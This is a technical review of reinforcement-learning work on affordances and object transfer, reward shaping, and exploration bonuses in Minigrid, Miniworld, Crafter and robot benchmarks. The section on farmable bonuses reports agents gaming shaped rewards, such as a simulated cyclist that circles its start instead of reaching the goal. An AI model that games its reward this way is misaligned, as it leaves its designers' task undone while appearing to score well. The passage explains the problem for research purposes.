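The distance d is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. An affordance is a set of state–action pairs in which the action achieves its intent.

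In a grid world, the intent of "move left" is to end up one tile to the left. If moves succeed 90% of the time, the distance between the intended and actual outcomes is 0.1 on open floor and 1 when there is a wall on the agent's left. Any tolerance from 0.1 to just below 1 therefore gives the same affordance, which covers every tile without a wall on its left.

Khetarpal and colleagues wanted agents to plan more efficiently. An agent that predicts only the results of afforded actions has less to learn from the same data. But a very strict tolerance excludes actions the agent needs, and plans in their grid world generally got worse as the set of actions shrank.

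Under this definition, an affordance depends on the state as well as the object. A ball affords picking up only when the agent is facing it and has a free hand. Affordances do not depend on reward, so a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent that is about to sleep and would be worse off for drinking it.

Leaving reward out of the definition makes some results ambiguous. The DQN agent trained on the red ball never picked up a purple box. It may not have recognised that it could, or it may have had no reason to, since only red balls had earned it reward. Counting pick-ups cannot distinguish these explanations. A better test would put the box in a doorway between the agent and the red ball, so that the agent would have to pick up the box to reach the ball it was trained to seek.

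### New look or new function

If a toy duck replaces the red ball and earns the same reward when picked up, only the object's appearance has changed. Formally this is a visual shift, so the theorem behind KAGE-Bench applies. It is still a harder test than turning the walls blue, because the agent cannot succeed by ignoring the change.

Suppose the red ball looks the same as before but bursts when the agent picks it up. A policy without memory must treat the ball as it did in training, however good its vision. If the agent gets no warning of the change, its first attempt can succeed only by luck. A useful test therefore has to measure how quickly the agent notices and adjusts, either within an episode or through further training.

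Tests that give objects a new appearance can be zero-shot, while tests that change an object's function without any visible sign mostly measure adaptation. Papers use the word "affordance" for both kinds of test.

### When a policy transfers exactly

Palattuparambil and colleagues give a precise condition for a new object to work like an old one. They split each state into u, the structure of the scene (such as where things are), and v, the identities of the objects. A mapping Φ assigns each identity in the target task to one in the source task. It is affordance-preserving if swapping identities leaves the rewards and transitions unchanged:

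$$R_{\text{target}}\big((u,v),a\big) = R_{\text{source}}\big((u,\Phi(v)),a\big)$$

$$T_{\text{target}}\big((u',v') \mid (u,v),a\big) = T_{\text{source}}\big((u',\Phi(v')) \mid (u,\Phi(v)),a\big)$$

In their Miniworld example, the agent has learned to pick up a blue box and avoid a green ball. In the target task, it must pick up a yellow duckie instead. Φ maps the duckie to the box and the green ball to itself. If the duckie is 1.0 units away and 34.3° to the left, the matching source state has a blue box in that position.

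If the policy receives the source state instead of the real one, it chooses each action with the same probability as it would for the box. The first condition ensures that the action earns the same reward, and the second that the next positions are equally likely in both tasks. The two tasks are then in matching states again, and the argument repeats until the episode ends. Writing h for the swap, so that h(u,v) = (u, Φ(v)), the expected returns are equal:

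$$V_{\text{target}}^{\pi \circ h}(s) = V_{\text{source}}^{\pi}\big(h(s)\big)$$

A policy that collects the box in 95% of source episodes will therefore collect the duckie in 95% of target episodes that start in matching positions, provided it receives the swapped state (π∘h). The result does not guarantee how the original policy will behave when its input shows the duckie. The conditions also exclude a duckie that slips out of the agent's grip or is so small that the agent has to stand closer to reach it.

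In practice the swap is imperfect. Palattuparambil and colleagues prove that if the imagined state is never further than ε from the correct one, the loss in value is at most

$$\frac{2\,L\,Q_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon$$

L limits how fast the policy's action probabilities change with its input, and Q_max is the largest possible expected return. With γ = 0.99 and a single reward of 1, the bound is 200Lε. Since the loss cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative once the imagined state shifts the action probabilities by more than half a percentage point. A DQN agent does not meet the condition on L because it always takes the action with the highest estimate, so a tiny change in the image can switch the action completely when two estimates nearly tie. The theorem gives a reason why a good swap should work, but it cannot be used to predict how well a particular swap will work.

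### Drawing the unfamiliar as the familiar

The group's earlier method, *MAGIK*, performed the swap with a neural network that encodes an image in two parts. One part describes the layout, and the other assigns the view to one of four classes: only a red ball, only a green ball, both, or neither. The network learned these classes from only about 600 labelled images. To get an agent that collected green balls to collect red ones, the researchers kept the layout and changed the class, so the network drew a green ball where the red one stood.

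When the task was to take only the red ball, the untouched agent took the green ball 8.8 times in ten and the red one 1.75 times. With the redrawn images, it took the red ball 9.0 times and never the green one. The red ball had been in the room throughout training, so the untouched agent failed because it had learned that red balls gave no reward, not because the ball was unfamiliar.

MAGIK needs a class for every object, so it cannot handle one it has never seen. ASPECT, published in April 2026, replaces the classes with captions. While the agent learns the source task, a similar network learns from the agent's images and matching captions to reconstruct each image from a layout code and a caption. A second network learns to predict the caption from the layout code, and the encoder learns to make that prediction fail, so the layout code keeps less information about the objects.

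In the target task, the system first captions the current image. A large language model then receives the caption, a description of the environment, the task the agent knows and the new task, and rewrites the caption in terms of the known task. For example, it changes "a yellow duckie" to "a blue box" and keeps the distance and angle the same. The network generates a new image from the layout code and the rewritten caption, and the old policy, with its weights unchanged, chooses an action from that image.

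### Seven target tasks

Palattuparambil and colleagues tested ASPECT in three environments. The red-ball task in Minigrid used a DQN agent and a sparse reward. In Miniworld, a PPO agent had learned the blue-box task with a shaped reward for getting closer. In a custom environment with fragile objects, a SAC agent had to apply enough force to lift each object without breaking it, also with a shaped reward.

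The three kinds of target task were a new object, a new object in a room with new colours or textures, and a reversal in which the old target became the object to avoid. The scores below are successes out of ten, averaged over five seeds, with a reported spread of at most 0.6 for ASPECT. Brief fine-tuning means 50,000 training steps on the target task in Minigrid, 20,000 in Miniworld and 10,000 with the fragile objects.

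| Target task | Environment | ASPECT, no training | Brief fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New object | Minigrid | 9.4 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| New object | Miniworld | 8.4 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Swapped weights | Fragile objects | 9.6 | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| New object, new room | Minigrid | 8.8 | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| New object, new room | Miniworld | 8.8 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Reversed | Minigrid | 9.0 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
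| Reversed | Miniworld | 8.4 | 5.6 | 9.8 |

On every task, ASPECT scored higher than brief fine-tuning and lower than full fine-tuning. In both Minigrid and Miniworld, its advantage over brief fine-tuning was largest in the reversed task, where the fine-tuned agents first had to unlearn their earlier behaviour. New textures did not lower its score in Miniworld because the language model also rewrites the floor and walls, so the brick textures never reach the policy.

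The untouched Miniworld policy behaved differently from the one in Minigrid. With the blue box gone, it picked up the duckie 2.8 times per ten episodes and the green ball only 0.2 times, so it may partly have learned to take whatever was not the green ball. In the reversed task, it took the blue box, its old target, 8.2 times and the duckie 2.8 times. The agent can carry several objects, and these counts total more than ten, so it must have taken both in some episodes. With ASPECT, it took the old target only 0.2 times.

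The same mathematics covers the reversed task, even though the reward has moved from one object to another. If Φ maps the duckie to the blue box and the blue box to the green ball, the reversed task is the source task with its objects' appearances changed. The agent cannot discover this mapping from the image, so ASPECT needs a written description of the new task.

The fragile-object test uses new combinations of familiar features, not a change of function. In the source task, the circle was light and needed little force, while the square was heavy and needed more. In the target task, the circle was heavy and the square was light. Without help, the agent lifted 2.8 objects out of ten and broke 4.6. It observed each object's weight as well as its shape, but the two always went together in training, so it could not have learned which of them determined the safe force. An agent that happened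 to rely on weight could have succeeded without help.

### What the captions supply

For the main results, a program wrote the captions by filling a template with each visible object's type, distance and angle, taken from the simulator. Palattuparambil and colleagues also tried freer captions from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, and ASPECT still took the right object 84 to 86% of the time in Miniworld. They also gave the vision-language model the true types, distances and angles, and told it to include the numbers. They then had stronger models rewrite inaccurate captions, or edited out objects that were not there.

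Neither version tests whether the system can recognise an unfamiliar object and locate it from pixels. If a caption puts a duckie 1.0 units away and 34.3° to the left, a short program could turn the agent, walk it forward and pick up the duckie without using the image. The training may even encourage ASPECT to get positions from the caption, because it penalises the layout code for containing information that is also in the caption. A plain agent that received the same captions would be a fairer comparison, and adding errors to the distances would show how much the system depends on them.

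The test also specifies the affordances in advance. The language model's instructions explain that the agent can pick up objects, and that one object may stand in for another if both afford the same action. Every object the agent had to collect in these rooms was portable. The results are good evidence that a language model can match a new goal to an old one, but they don't show that the system can find out what an unfamiliar object does.

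The fragile-object environment gives the agent a list of 12 numbers instead of an image, so its result doesn't test visual generalisation. Palattuparambil and colleagues present the three environments as evidence that ASPECT works with any kind of observation, reward or algorithm, though all of these changed together between environments.

Even with accurate captions, objects very close to the camera can come out distorted, and the replacement object is occasionally missing from the image. When it is missing, the agent acts on a picture of an empty room while standing in front of its target.

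### New looks for many objects at once

*Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* (Stanić, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses a larger world, Crafter, for a test without captions in which many objects change appearance together. Several kinds of object, including trees, cows and stones, have four appearances each, but what they do stays the same. The agents trained mostly on the original appearance and were tested only on the other three.

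The score combines the 22 achievements in a way that gives extra weight to rare ones:

$$S = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1$$

Here s_i is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. The table compares a PPO agent with an ordinary image network to one that divides the image into patches and learns which patches to attend to. Each figure is the average of ten training runs.

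| Share of objects with each new look in training | Ordinary network: training | Ordinary network: test | Patch network: training | Patch network: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 16% | 9.9 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| 4% | 10.1 | 9.1 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| 1% | 10.5 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 0% | 10.5 | 7.3 | 11.1 | 8.0 |

Only the last row tests the agents on appearances they had never seen. Both agents lost about 30% of their score there. This probably understates their effect, because water and some other things looked the same as before and the agents could still use them. Stanić and colleagues attribute the remaining success to these unchanged objects and to chance.

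The patch network is better mainly at learning from rare examples. When each new look made up 1% of the objects in training, it lost only 1.0 point in the test, while the ordinary network did no better than if it had never seen the new looks. When training included none of the new looks, the two networks' test scores differed by 0.7 points, less than the variation between training runs of the patch network.

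Robotics researchers have built physical tests of the same kind, but with policies that learn from human demonstrations instead of rewards. Fortier, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox*, made a box from six interchangeable modules, which include buttons, sliders, switches, wires and a knob. They fine-tuned two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.6, on 1,993 demonstrations with the modules in one arrangement. They then rearranged the modules, leaving every button and switch working as before, and gave the models the same 60 instructions.

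Both models did fairly well on the original box and much worse on the rearranged ones. GR00T-N1.6 usually moved the robot's arms to where the module used to be, although a camera showed the whole box. π0.5 often froze. Performance fell even on switches that had not moved, perhaps because their neighbours had changed. When Fortier and colleagues turned the wire module upside down without moving it, GR00T-N1.6 often pulled out a wire, but always one of the wrong colour. From the failure rate alone, it would have seemed that the model lacked knowledge of affordances, when in fact it was choosing the wrong target.

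*A²-VLA* (2026) gives robots unfamiliar tools. An AI agent develops methods for identifying the parts of a tool that matter for its use, then tests and refines them in simulation. In simulated transfers between tools, this approach reached 86.1% success, compared with 37.8% when GPT-6 Astra predicted the affordances directly. In a task with a ring, studying more tools beforehand generally made success on unseen tools higher and more consistent. Variety helps for the same reason as in Crafter, because an agent that studies only one or two tools may pick out features that other tools lack.

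### Familiar objects with new rules

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) extends Minigrid by changing the rules during training without telling the agent. Its 11 changes include making a different key open the door, making lava harmless, and requiring the agent to issue the pick-up command twice. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a later account of NovGrid, stresses that the agent cannot see these changes and has to experience them.

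Balloch and colleagues sort the changes by their effect on the length of the best solution. A barrier makes it longer, as when a door needs two keys instead of one. A shortcut makes it shorter, and a delta, such as a switch from the yellow key to the blue one, leaves it the same. The generalisation gap does not detect when an agent misses a shortcut. If lava becomes harmless, an agent that keeps walking around it will score exactly as before, so its gap will be zero even though it never finds the quicker route.

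For their demonstration, they trained a PPO agent for 500,000 steps in a 6×6 grid with two keys and one door, then changed which key worked. The agent's average reward fell to about 0.05, compared with zero for a random agent. It rose to 0.22 after one more episode of training and took about 300,000 steps to level off at 0.8, below its earlier level. Relearning was slow, but the agent had no memory, so it could not reason within an episode that the yellow key had failed and it should try the blue one. A policy with a memory could in principle solve the changed task in its first episode.

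*Mars*, by Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), makes more extensive changes to Crafter. Mining stone may yield diamonds, cows may attack, and lava may be safe to walk on. A program checks that every achievement remains possible, since random changes could easily create a deadlock, such as needing a wooden pickaxe to collect wood. The worlds contain only familiar objects, with different functions or effects.

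All the methods, including language models and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and DreamerV3, did worse in the altered worlds than in ordinary Crafter. But Tang and colleagues trained PPO and DreamerV3 from scratch in each world for a million steps. These agents had no prior knowledge of cows or lava to unlearn, so their lower scores suggest that the altered worlds are harder in themselves. Misleading prior knowledge explains only the part of a language model's drop in score that exceeds this added difficulty. A separate test in *Mars* comes closer to measuring transfer because it puts a DreamerV3 agent trained in ordinary Crafter into the altered worlds.

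Later work has focused on language models that write down the new rules as they discover them. In *WALL-E 2.0* (2025), a learned world model checks each action against these rules before the agent takes it.

### Learning affordances by trying things

An agent could also learn in advance how to find out what things do. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, let agents explore several environments with no task, under the reward

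$$r = \frac{1}{N(s') + N(c)}$$

N(s') counts how often the agent has reached the new state, and N(c) counts how often it has caused that change in the environment. Walking into a wall changes nothing and soon earns almost no reward, while picking up a key is a rare change and keeps earning reward for longer. This preference then guides exploration in new environments until the agent finds the real reward. In unseen Minigrid and Habitat environments, the method matched or beat earlier exploration methods.

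Nagarajan and Grauman (2020), in *Learning Affordance Landscapes for Interaction Exploration in 3D Environments*, had agents learn a map of affordances as they explored. The agents worked in AI2-iTHOR's 30 kitchens, 20 for training and five each for validation and testing. They could take, put, open, close, turn on, turn off and slice, and earned a reward of 1 the first time an action worked on a given object. Every attempt also became a training example. If the agent opened a cupboard, the pixels around that spot were labelled "openable" in every frame of the episode that showed it. A second network learned from these examples to predict where in an image each action would work, and the policy received its predictions along with the image.

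In the unseen kitchens, the agents found 22% of the possible interactions in 1,024 steps, compared with 17% for agents rewarded only for approaching new objects and 10% for random agents. Only 8% of the agents' attempts succeeded, though this was about twice the rate of the next best method. The split held out kitchens but not object categories, so these figures are evidence of generalisation to new rooms only.

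The exploration also prepared the agents for tasks with several steps. Nagarajan and Grauman gave each agent 500,000 further frames of training per task and measured success in the same kitchens:

| Task | Trained from scratch | Best other exploration method | Affordance exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take an object out of a drawer or cabinet | 8.75% | 18.50% | 27.25% |
| Put an object away and close the door | 6.25% | 10.75% | 27.00% |
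| Put an object in the sink and turn on the tap | 1.25% | 1.50% | 3.75% |
| Put a pan on the stove and light the burner | 1.75% | 2.25% | 19.00% |

The agents collected sparse labels. According to *Learning Affordances from Interactive Exploration using an Object-level Map* (2025), this is because the method keeps no lasting map of objects, so an agent cannot recognise a cupboard it has already opened. Some labels were also wrong, because trying to open a cupboard that is already open fails, and the agent then labels it as something that does not open.

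Slicing shows the limits of an affordance map based on a single image. The agent can slice an object only if it has already picked up a knife, and every method found fewer than 1% of the possible slices. An apple looks the same whether or not the agent is holding a knife, so a map that labels apples "sliceable" or "not sliceable" will be wrong in one of the two cases. Nagarajan and Grauman suggest giving the map information about what the agent is holding, which would bring it closer to the formal definition, where an affordance depends on the whole state.

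## How sparse and shaped rewards work

If an agent is rewarded only for slicing an apple, it gets no reward that would teach it to pick up the knife until it has sliced one. Experimenters can wait for the agent to succeed by chance, or they can add rewards that it will receive sooner. Added rewards can change what the agent learns to do as well as how fast it learns.

### Minigrid's default reward

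The Farama Foundation's *Four Rooms* page gives Minigrid's default reward for success as

$$R = 1 - 0.9 \cdot \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{step limit}}$$

and 0 for failure. An agent that reaches the goal in 50 of 100 allowed steps earns 0.55, and one that gets there on the last step earns 0.1.

Taking fewer steps raises the reward more when the step limit is lower. In DoorKey-8x8, the agent has 640 steps to find a key, unlock a door and reach the goal. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) calculates a reward of 0.9747 for an 18-step route and 0.9606 for a 28-step route. With a limit of 100 steps, the same routes would earn 0.838 and 0.748.

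Larger grids have higher step limits, as *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes, and this can distort a generalisation test. An agent that needs 20 of 100 steps in a small training room earns 0.82. If it needs 40 of 400 steps in a large test room, it earns 0.91. The generalisation gap is −0.09, although the agent needed twice as many steps in the test.

Average rewards are also ambiguous. An average of 0.55 could come from an agent that always succeeds halfway through the time limit, or from one that succeeds almost immediately in 58% of episodes and fails in the rest. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) therefore also reports the success rate, and warns that an average near zero usually means no successes rather than slow progress.

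The formula also depends on the time elapsed, which the image does not show, so the same final step onto the same goal square can earn 0.9 or 0.2. For this reason, *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) replaces the default reward with −1 for every step and a large reward at the goal. Every step then has a reward, but the −1 does not guide the agent because it is the same whichever way the agent moves.

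### Why random exploration rarely finds the goal

An untrained agent acts roughly at random. Minigrid has seven actions, so the chance of producing a particular ten-action sequence is 1 in 7¹⁰, or about 1 in 282 million. Many sequences lead to a nearby goal, so the real odds are better, but they fall steeply when the route is long or requires actions in a fixed order. Until the first success, every episode returns 0, so the rewards provide no evidence that any action is better than another.

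In *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Aphale and Singh (2026) trained PPO agents on 200 Minigrid levels and tested them on 100 others. In MultiRoom, where the agent has to pass through a chain of rooms, it did not learn the task in any of six training runs. In DoorKey, it learned the task in three of six runs, and the final success rate was 0.46.

They then let some training episodes start closer to success, and moved those starts back towards the normal one as the agent improved. The reward, the algorithm and the amount of training stayed the same. All six runs now solved each task, with final success rates of 1.00 in MultiRoom and 0.95 in DoorKey from the normal start. The agents could evidently learn from the sparse reward once they could reach it. But this method needs a simulator that can restore saved situations, which limits its use on physical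 robots.

### Paying for progress without changing the best policy

Most experimenters who want to help an agent change the reward instead. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that is safe to add. The experimenter gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. A step from s to s′ then earns, on top of the normal reward,

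$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The terms cancel over an episode. For three steps, with the usual discounting,

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general result for an episode of N steps:

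$$G_{\text{shaped}} = G + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero where the episode ends, shaping changes the return only by −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts and not on its actions. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, set out the original proof, which works with the value of each action. Let Q*(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

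$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R + \gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

This is the same equation for a task with the shaped reward, so that task's action values are Q*(s,a) − Φ(s). Subtracting Φ(s) doesn't change the ranking of actions in a state, because it is the same for all of them.

Take a corridor with the goal at one end. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, and γ is 0.99.

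| Move | Calculation | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| From distance 4 to 3 | 0.99 × (−3) + 4 | 1.03 |
| From distance 3 to 4 | 0.99 × (−4) + 3 | −0.96 |
| Stay at distance 4 | 0.99 × (−4) + 4 | 0.04 |

A step forward and a step back earn a shaping reward of 1.03 − 0.99 × 0.96, or about 0.08, the same as standing still for two steps. Walking straight to the goal earns 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00, which add up to exactly 4 after discounting. Standing still forever also earns 4, and so does stepping back and forth forever. The returns of these policies therefore differ only by the reward at the goal, as they did before the shaping.

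### Bonuses that an agent can farm

Suppose the experimenter instead gives a bonus of 1 for every step towards the goal and no penalty for a step away. If reaching the goal is also worth 1, an agent that walks straight to it from distance 4 collects 3.94 in bonuses and 0.97 for the goal. An agent that steps back and forth for 100 steps collects 31.9, so the best policy is now to avoid the goal.

Some agents have learned to collect shaping rewards without completing the task. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk with a robot footballer that earns a bonus for getting the ball, because the bonuses could outweigh the reward for scoring.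 Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of this kind to rewards that are not based on a potential.

In DoorKey, a bonus for picking up the key would be just as easy to exploit, because the agent can drop the key and pick it up again. A potential that is higher while the agent holds the key would penalise it for dropping the key. Ng and colleagues used a potential of this kind, which rose with each flag, in a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order.

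### A good potential can still teach slowly

The theorem identifies the best policy but not how long an agent will take to find it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping has the same effect on Q-learning (the method on which DQN is based) as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimated value of every action in state s. Shaping can therefore speed up learning, but a bad choice of Φ can slow it down. If the initial estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal.

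Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the true optimal value of each state as the potential in a 25×25 grid. Every optimal move then earned 0 and every other move earned less. An agent whose value estimates started at 0 learned quickly, but agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

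Adding a constant to the potential can also affect learning, although it does not change the best policy. If the corridor's potential is 200 minus the distance, the step from distance 4 to 3 earns −0.97 instead of 1.03. An agent that judges by its first few rewards may then avoid the right direction. Müller and Kudenko suggest choosing the constant to suit the agent's starting estimates, which is easier than changing a neural network's starting estimates.

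The potential must count as zero wherever an episode stops, even if it stops in an ordinary state because time has run out. Otherwise, the agent can learn the wrong behaviour. Grześ gives an example with two exits, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the last step earns 109.9 at the first exit and 990 at the second, before subtracting the potential of the previous state, which is the same for both. The agent therefore learns to take the exit with no reward.

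This correction preserves the best policy but can mislead an agent early in training. Suppose there is lava beside the corridor at distance 4. Stepping into it ends the episode and earns 0 + 4 = 4, while a step towards the goal earns only 1.03. Reaching the goal still earns more over the whole episode, because both routes earn 4 from the shaping and only the goal adds the real reward. But the agent cannot learn this until it has reached the goal. Müller and Kudenko warn that large rewards at the end of an episode can lead agents to focus on ending it however they can.

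The guarantee is also limited to the training levels. Suppose the red ball is the only red object and the only round object in every training room. A policy that goes to anything red and one that goes to anything round will earn the same return, with or without shaping. They behave differently only when a test room contains, say, a red box and a green ball. Shaping might make training more likely to produce one policy than the other, but only experiments on held-out levels can show whether it does.

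### Distances the agent cannot see

An experimenter can reward an agent for getting closer to a goal only by knowing where the goal is, which the agent often doesn't know. In the first-person experiments of *From Sparse to Dense*, the agent saw only images, while the simulator used the true distance to the goal to calculate the dense reward. The potential was the greatest possible distance minus the current distance.

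A reward based on straight-line distance can mislead the agent when there are walls. If a television is two metres away behind a wall but twelve metres away through the door, the first steps towards the door may increase the straight-line distance and earn the agent a penalty. Using path length avoids this problem, but calculating it requires a floor plan, so the agent receives feedback based on a map that it never sees.

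The terms of a potential-based reward still cancel when the agent cannot observe the potential, because they depend only on the route. But the rewards may be hard to learn from, because two stretches of corridor can look identical even though a step forward leads towards the goal in one and away from it in the other. A policy without memory then gets the same image in both places, but the step earns +1.03 in the first and −0.96 in the second.

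Using hidden distances in training is acceptable because a zero-shot test requires no reward. But comparisons are unfair if one method trains with path lengths and another with only a sparse reward. Relying on hidden distances also limits where the agent can keep learning, because nobody can calculate the same reward in an unmapped building.

### Bonuses for novelty when every level is new

An exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, so the experimenter does not have to know where the goal is. A common bonus is 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s across all of training. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compares such a lifetime bonus with one that resets each episode and gives 1 for the first visit to each place.

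They used a MiniHack task in which the agent must cross a series of rooms to reach a goal, and dies if it touches the walls, which are made of lava. Both bonuses counted visits to map coordinates. Without a bonus, agents scored close to zero. These are average rewards over five training runs:

| Different maps in training | Lifetime bonus | Per-episode bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
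| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Never repeated | 0.00 | 0.87 |

With a single map, the lifetime bonus shrinks in places the agent has visited often and draws it towards new ones until it finds the goal. When the maps change, the agent may use up the bonus for the top-left corner on maps where that corner is empty, and then have no incentive to go there when it contains the goal. Counting complete states instead of coordinates would make everything seem equally novel, because almost every state in a new level is unique. The per-episode bonus avoids both problems by encouraging the agent to cover as much of each map as it can.

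The result depends on what the bonus counts. When Henaff and colleagues also counted the game's text messages, such as "The door opens!", on maps that never repeated, the lifetime bonus now scored 0.99 and the per-episode bonus 0.59. An opening door is a sign of progress on every map, so experience from earlier maps remains useful. Lifetime bonuses work when the same features are valuable from one level to the next, which isn't the case for coordinates in a random maze.

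The per-episode bonus can also fail when there isn't time to see everything. On a single fixed map of branching corridors, the lifetime bonus scored 0.96 but the per-episode bonus scored 0.10, probably because it rewarded exploring a dead end as much as exploring the right corridor. Multiplying the two bonuses gave at least 0.83 in all four settings where Henaff and colleagues tried it.

Exact counts don't work for camera images, because hardly any two are identical. The E3B method instead turns each image into a list of features and gives a larger reward when they differ from those seen earlier in the episode. In Habitat's scanned buildings, E3B explored well and two lifetime bonuses did poorly. The lifetime bonuses did better than E3B in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose map never changes.

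A per-episode count stops an agent from earning the full bonus again by moving between the same two places, but it can also leave places unexplored. In an example from Parisi and colleagues, an agent starts at A and can go to B or D. It can move back and forth between B and C, but D is a dead end. If the counts are reset at the start of every episode, going to B and C always brings more novelty than going to D, so an agent with no other reward never learns to visit D. Parisi and colleagues instead reset the counts at random times, so the agent often begins an episode with some record of where it has been.

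Exploration bonuses are usually not based on a potential function, so they can change the best policy. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) makes this point about E3B and NovelD, a similar method. If the bonus is too large, the agent may get more reward from exploring the rooms than from finishing the task.

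### Is a denser reward easier to learn from?

Researchers often attribute a task's difficulty to sparse, or infrequent, rewards. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) tested this idea in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*. They define reward density as the share of possible transitions that give more than the usual reward, which is typically zero.

Their first example is a small maze with 101 transitions, three of which lead to the exit and earn a reward. Blocking four unrewarded transitions raises the density from 3/101 to 3/97, but an agent moving at random then reaches the exit less often. This shows that a denser reward does not always make a task easier, but the change in density is tiny, so the example is weak evidence of how density and difficulty are usually related.

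Molinghen and Lenaerts are mainly concerned with unrewarded subgoals, which are steps that earn no reward but that every successful route must include, such as picking up the key in DoorKey. They studied a cooperative grid world in which an agent can block a laser of its own colour so that others can cross. Agents earn rewards for collecting gems and reaching the exit, but not for crossing a laser. MASER and HAVEN, two methods designed to discover subgoals, did no better than VDN, a simpler method for training teams. When crossing a laser also earned a reward, all the methods solved the task.

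An experiment in a smaller version of this world rewarded each agent's first crossing of each laser, either immediately or after a delay of one to four steps. These rewards were potential-based, so the best policy was the same in every version. The agents could also see a countdown to each delayed reward. Rewards were equally dense for all five delays, but over 30 training runs for each, the agents learned better policies when the reward came sooner. The experiment used one small map that the agents could see in full, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a first-person simulator.

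Malegaonkar and colleagues found that what a reward pays for can matter just as much. In their MysteryPath task, a single agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. If it steps off, it goes back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so it can succeed by remembering its mistakes. They trained five kinds of network with memory, using ten training runs for each:

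| Reward | Range of success rates |
|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the goal | 0.14–0.20 |
| The same, plus 0.1 for each advance along the path | 0.26–0.75 |
| The same, plus a tiny amount for re-entering known tiles | 0.02–0.07 |
| The same, minus 1/128 for each step off the path | 0.00 |

The second and third rewards are equally dense, but one encourages progress that the agent has to remember, while the other encourages covering the same ground again. Describing a reward only as "dense" therefore omits what matters most for the agent's learning, which is the behaviour the reward encourages.

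The last row shows that a small penalty can discourage exploration. Finding the path was still the best strategy, but the agents learned to avoid falling by staying on tiles they knew to be safe until the 128-step limit. An exploration bonus fixed this in networks with a good enough memory. With the E3B bonus, the score of a network called RetNet rose from 0.00 to 0.55, about the same as with E3B and no penalty.

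E3B had very different effects on different networks. When the only other reward was for reaching the goal, it raised RetNet's success from 0.16 to 0.56, but raised that of a GRU, an older and widely used memory network, only from 0.14 to 0.18. The success of a network without memory fell from 0.06 to zero, because an agent can't use a safe tile it has discovered if it can't remember it. E3B also lowered RetNet's success from 0.75 to 0.61 when the agent was already rewarded for progress along the path.

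## What reward density does to transfer

A reward that helps an agent learn in familiar rooms may not help it in a room with new walls. To test this, an experimenter has to change only the reward, keeping the levels, observations, algorithm and amount of training the same, and compare the agents' success on unseen levels.

Even then, the reward can affect the test score by changing how well agents learn the task or how well what they learn transfers. Suppose agents with a dense reward succeed in 80% of training levels and 60% of test levels, while agents with a sparse reward succeed in 60% and 45%. The dense reward helps agents learn the task and gives the better test score, but both groups keep three quarters of their training success, so there is no sign that it improves transfer.

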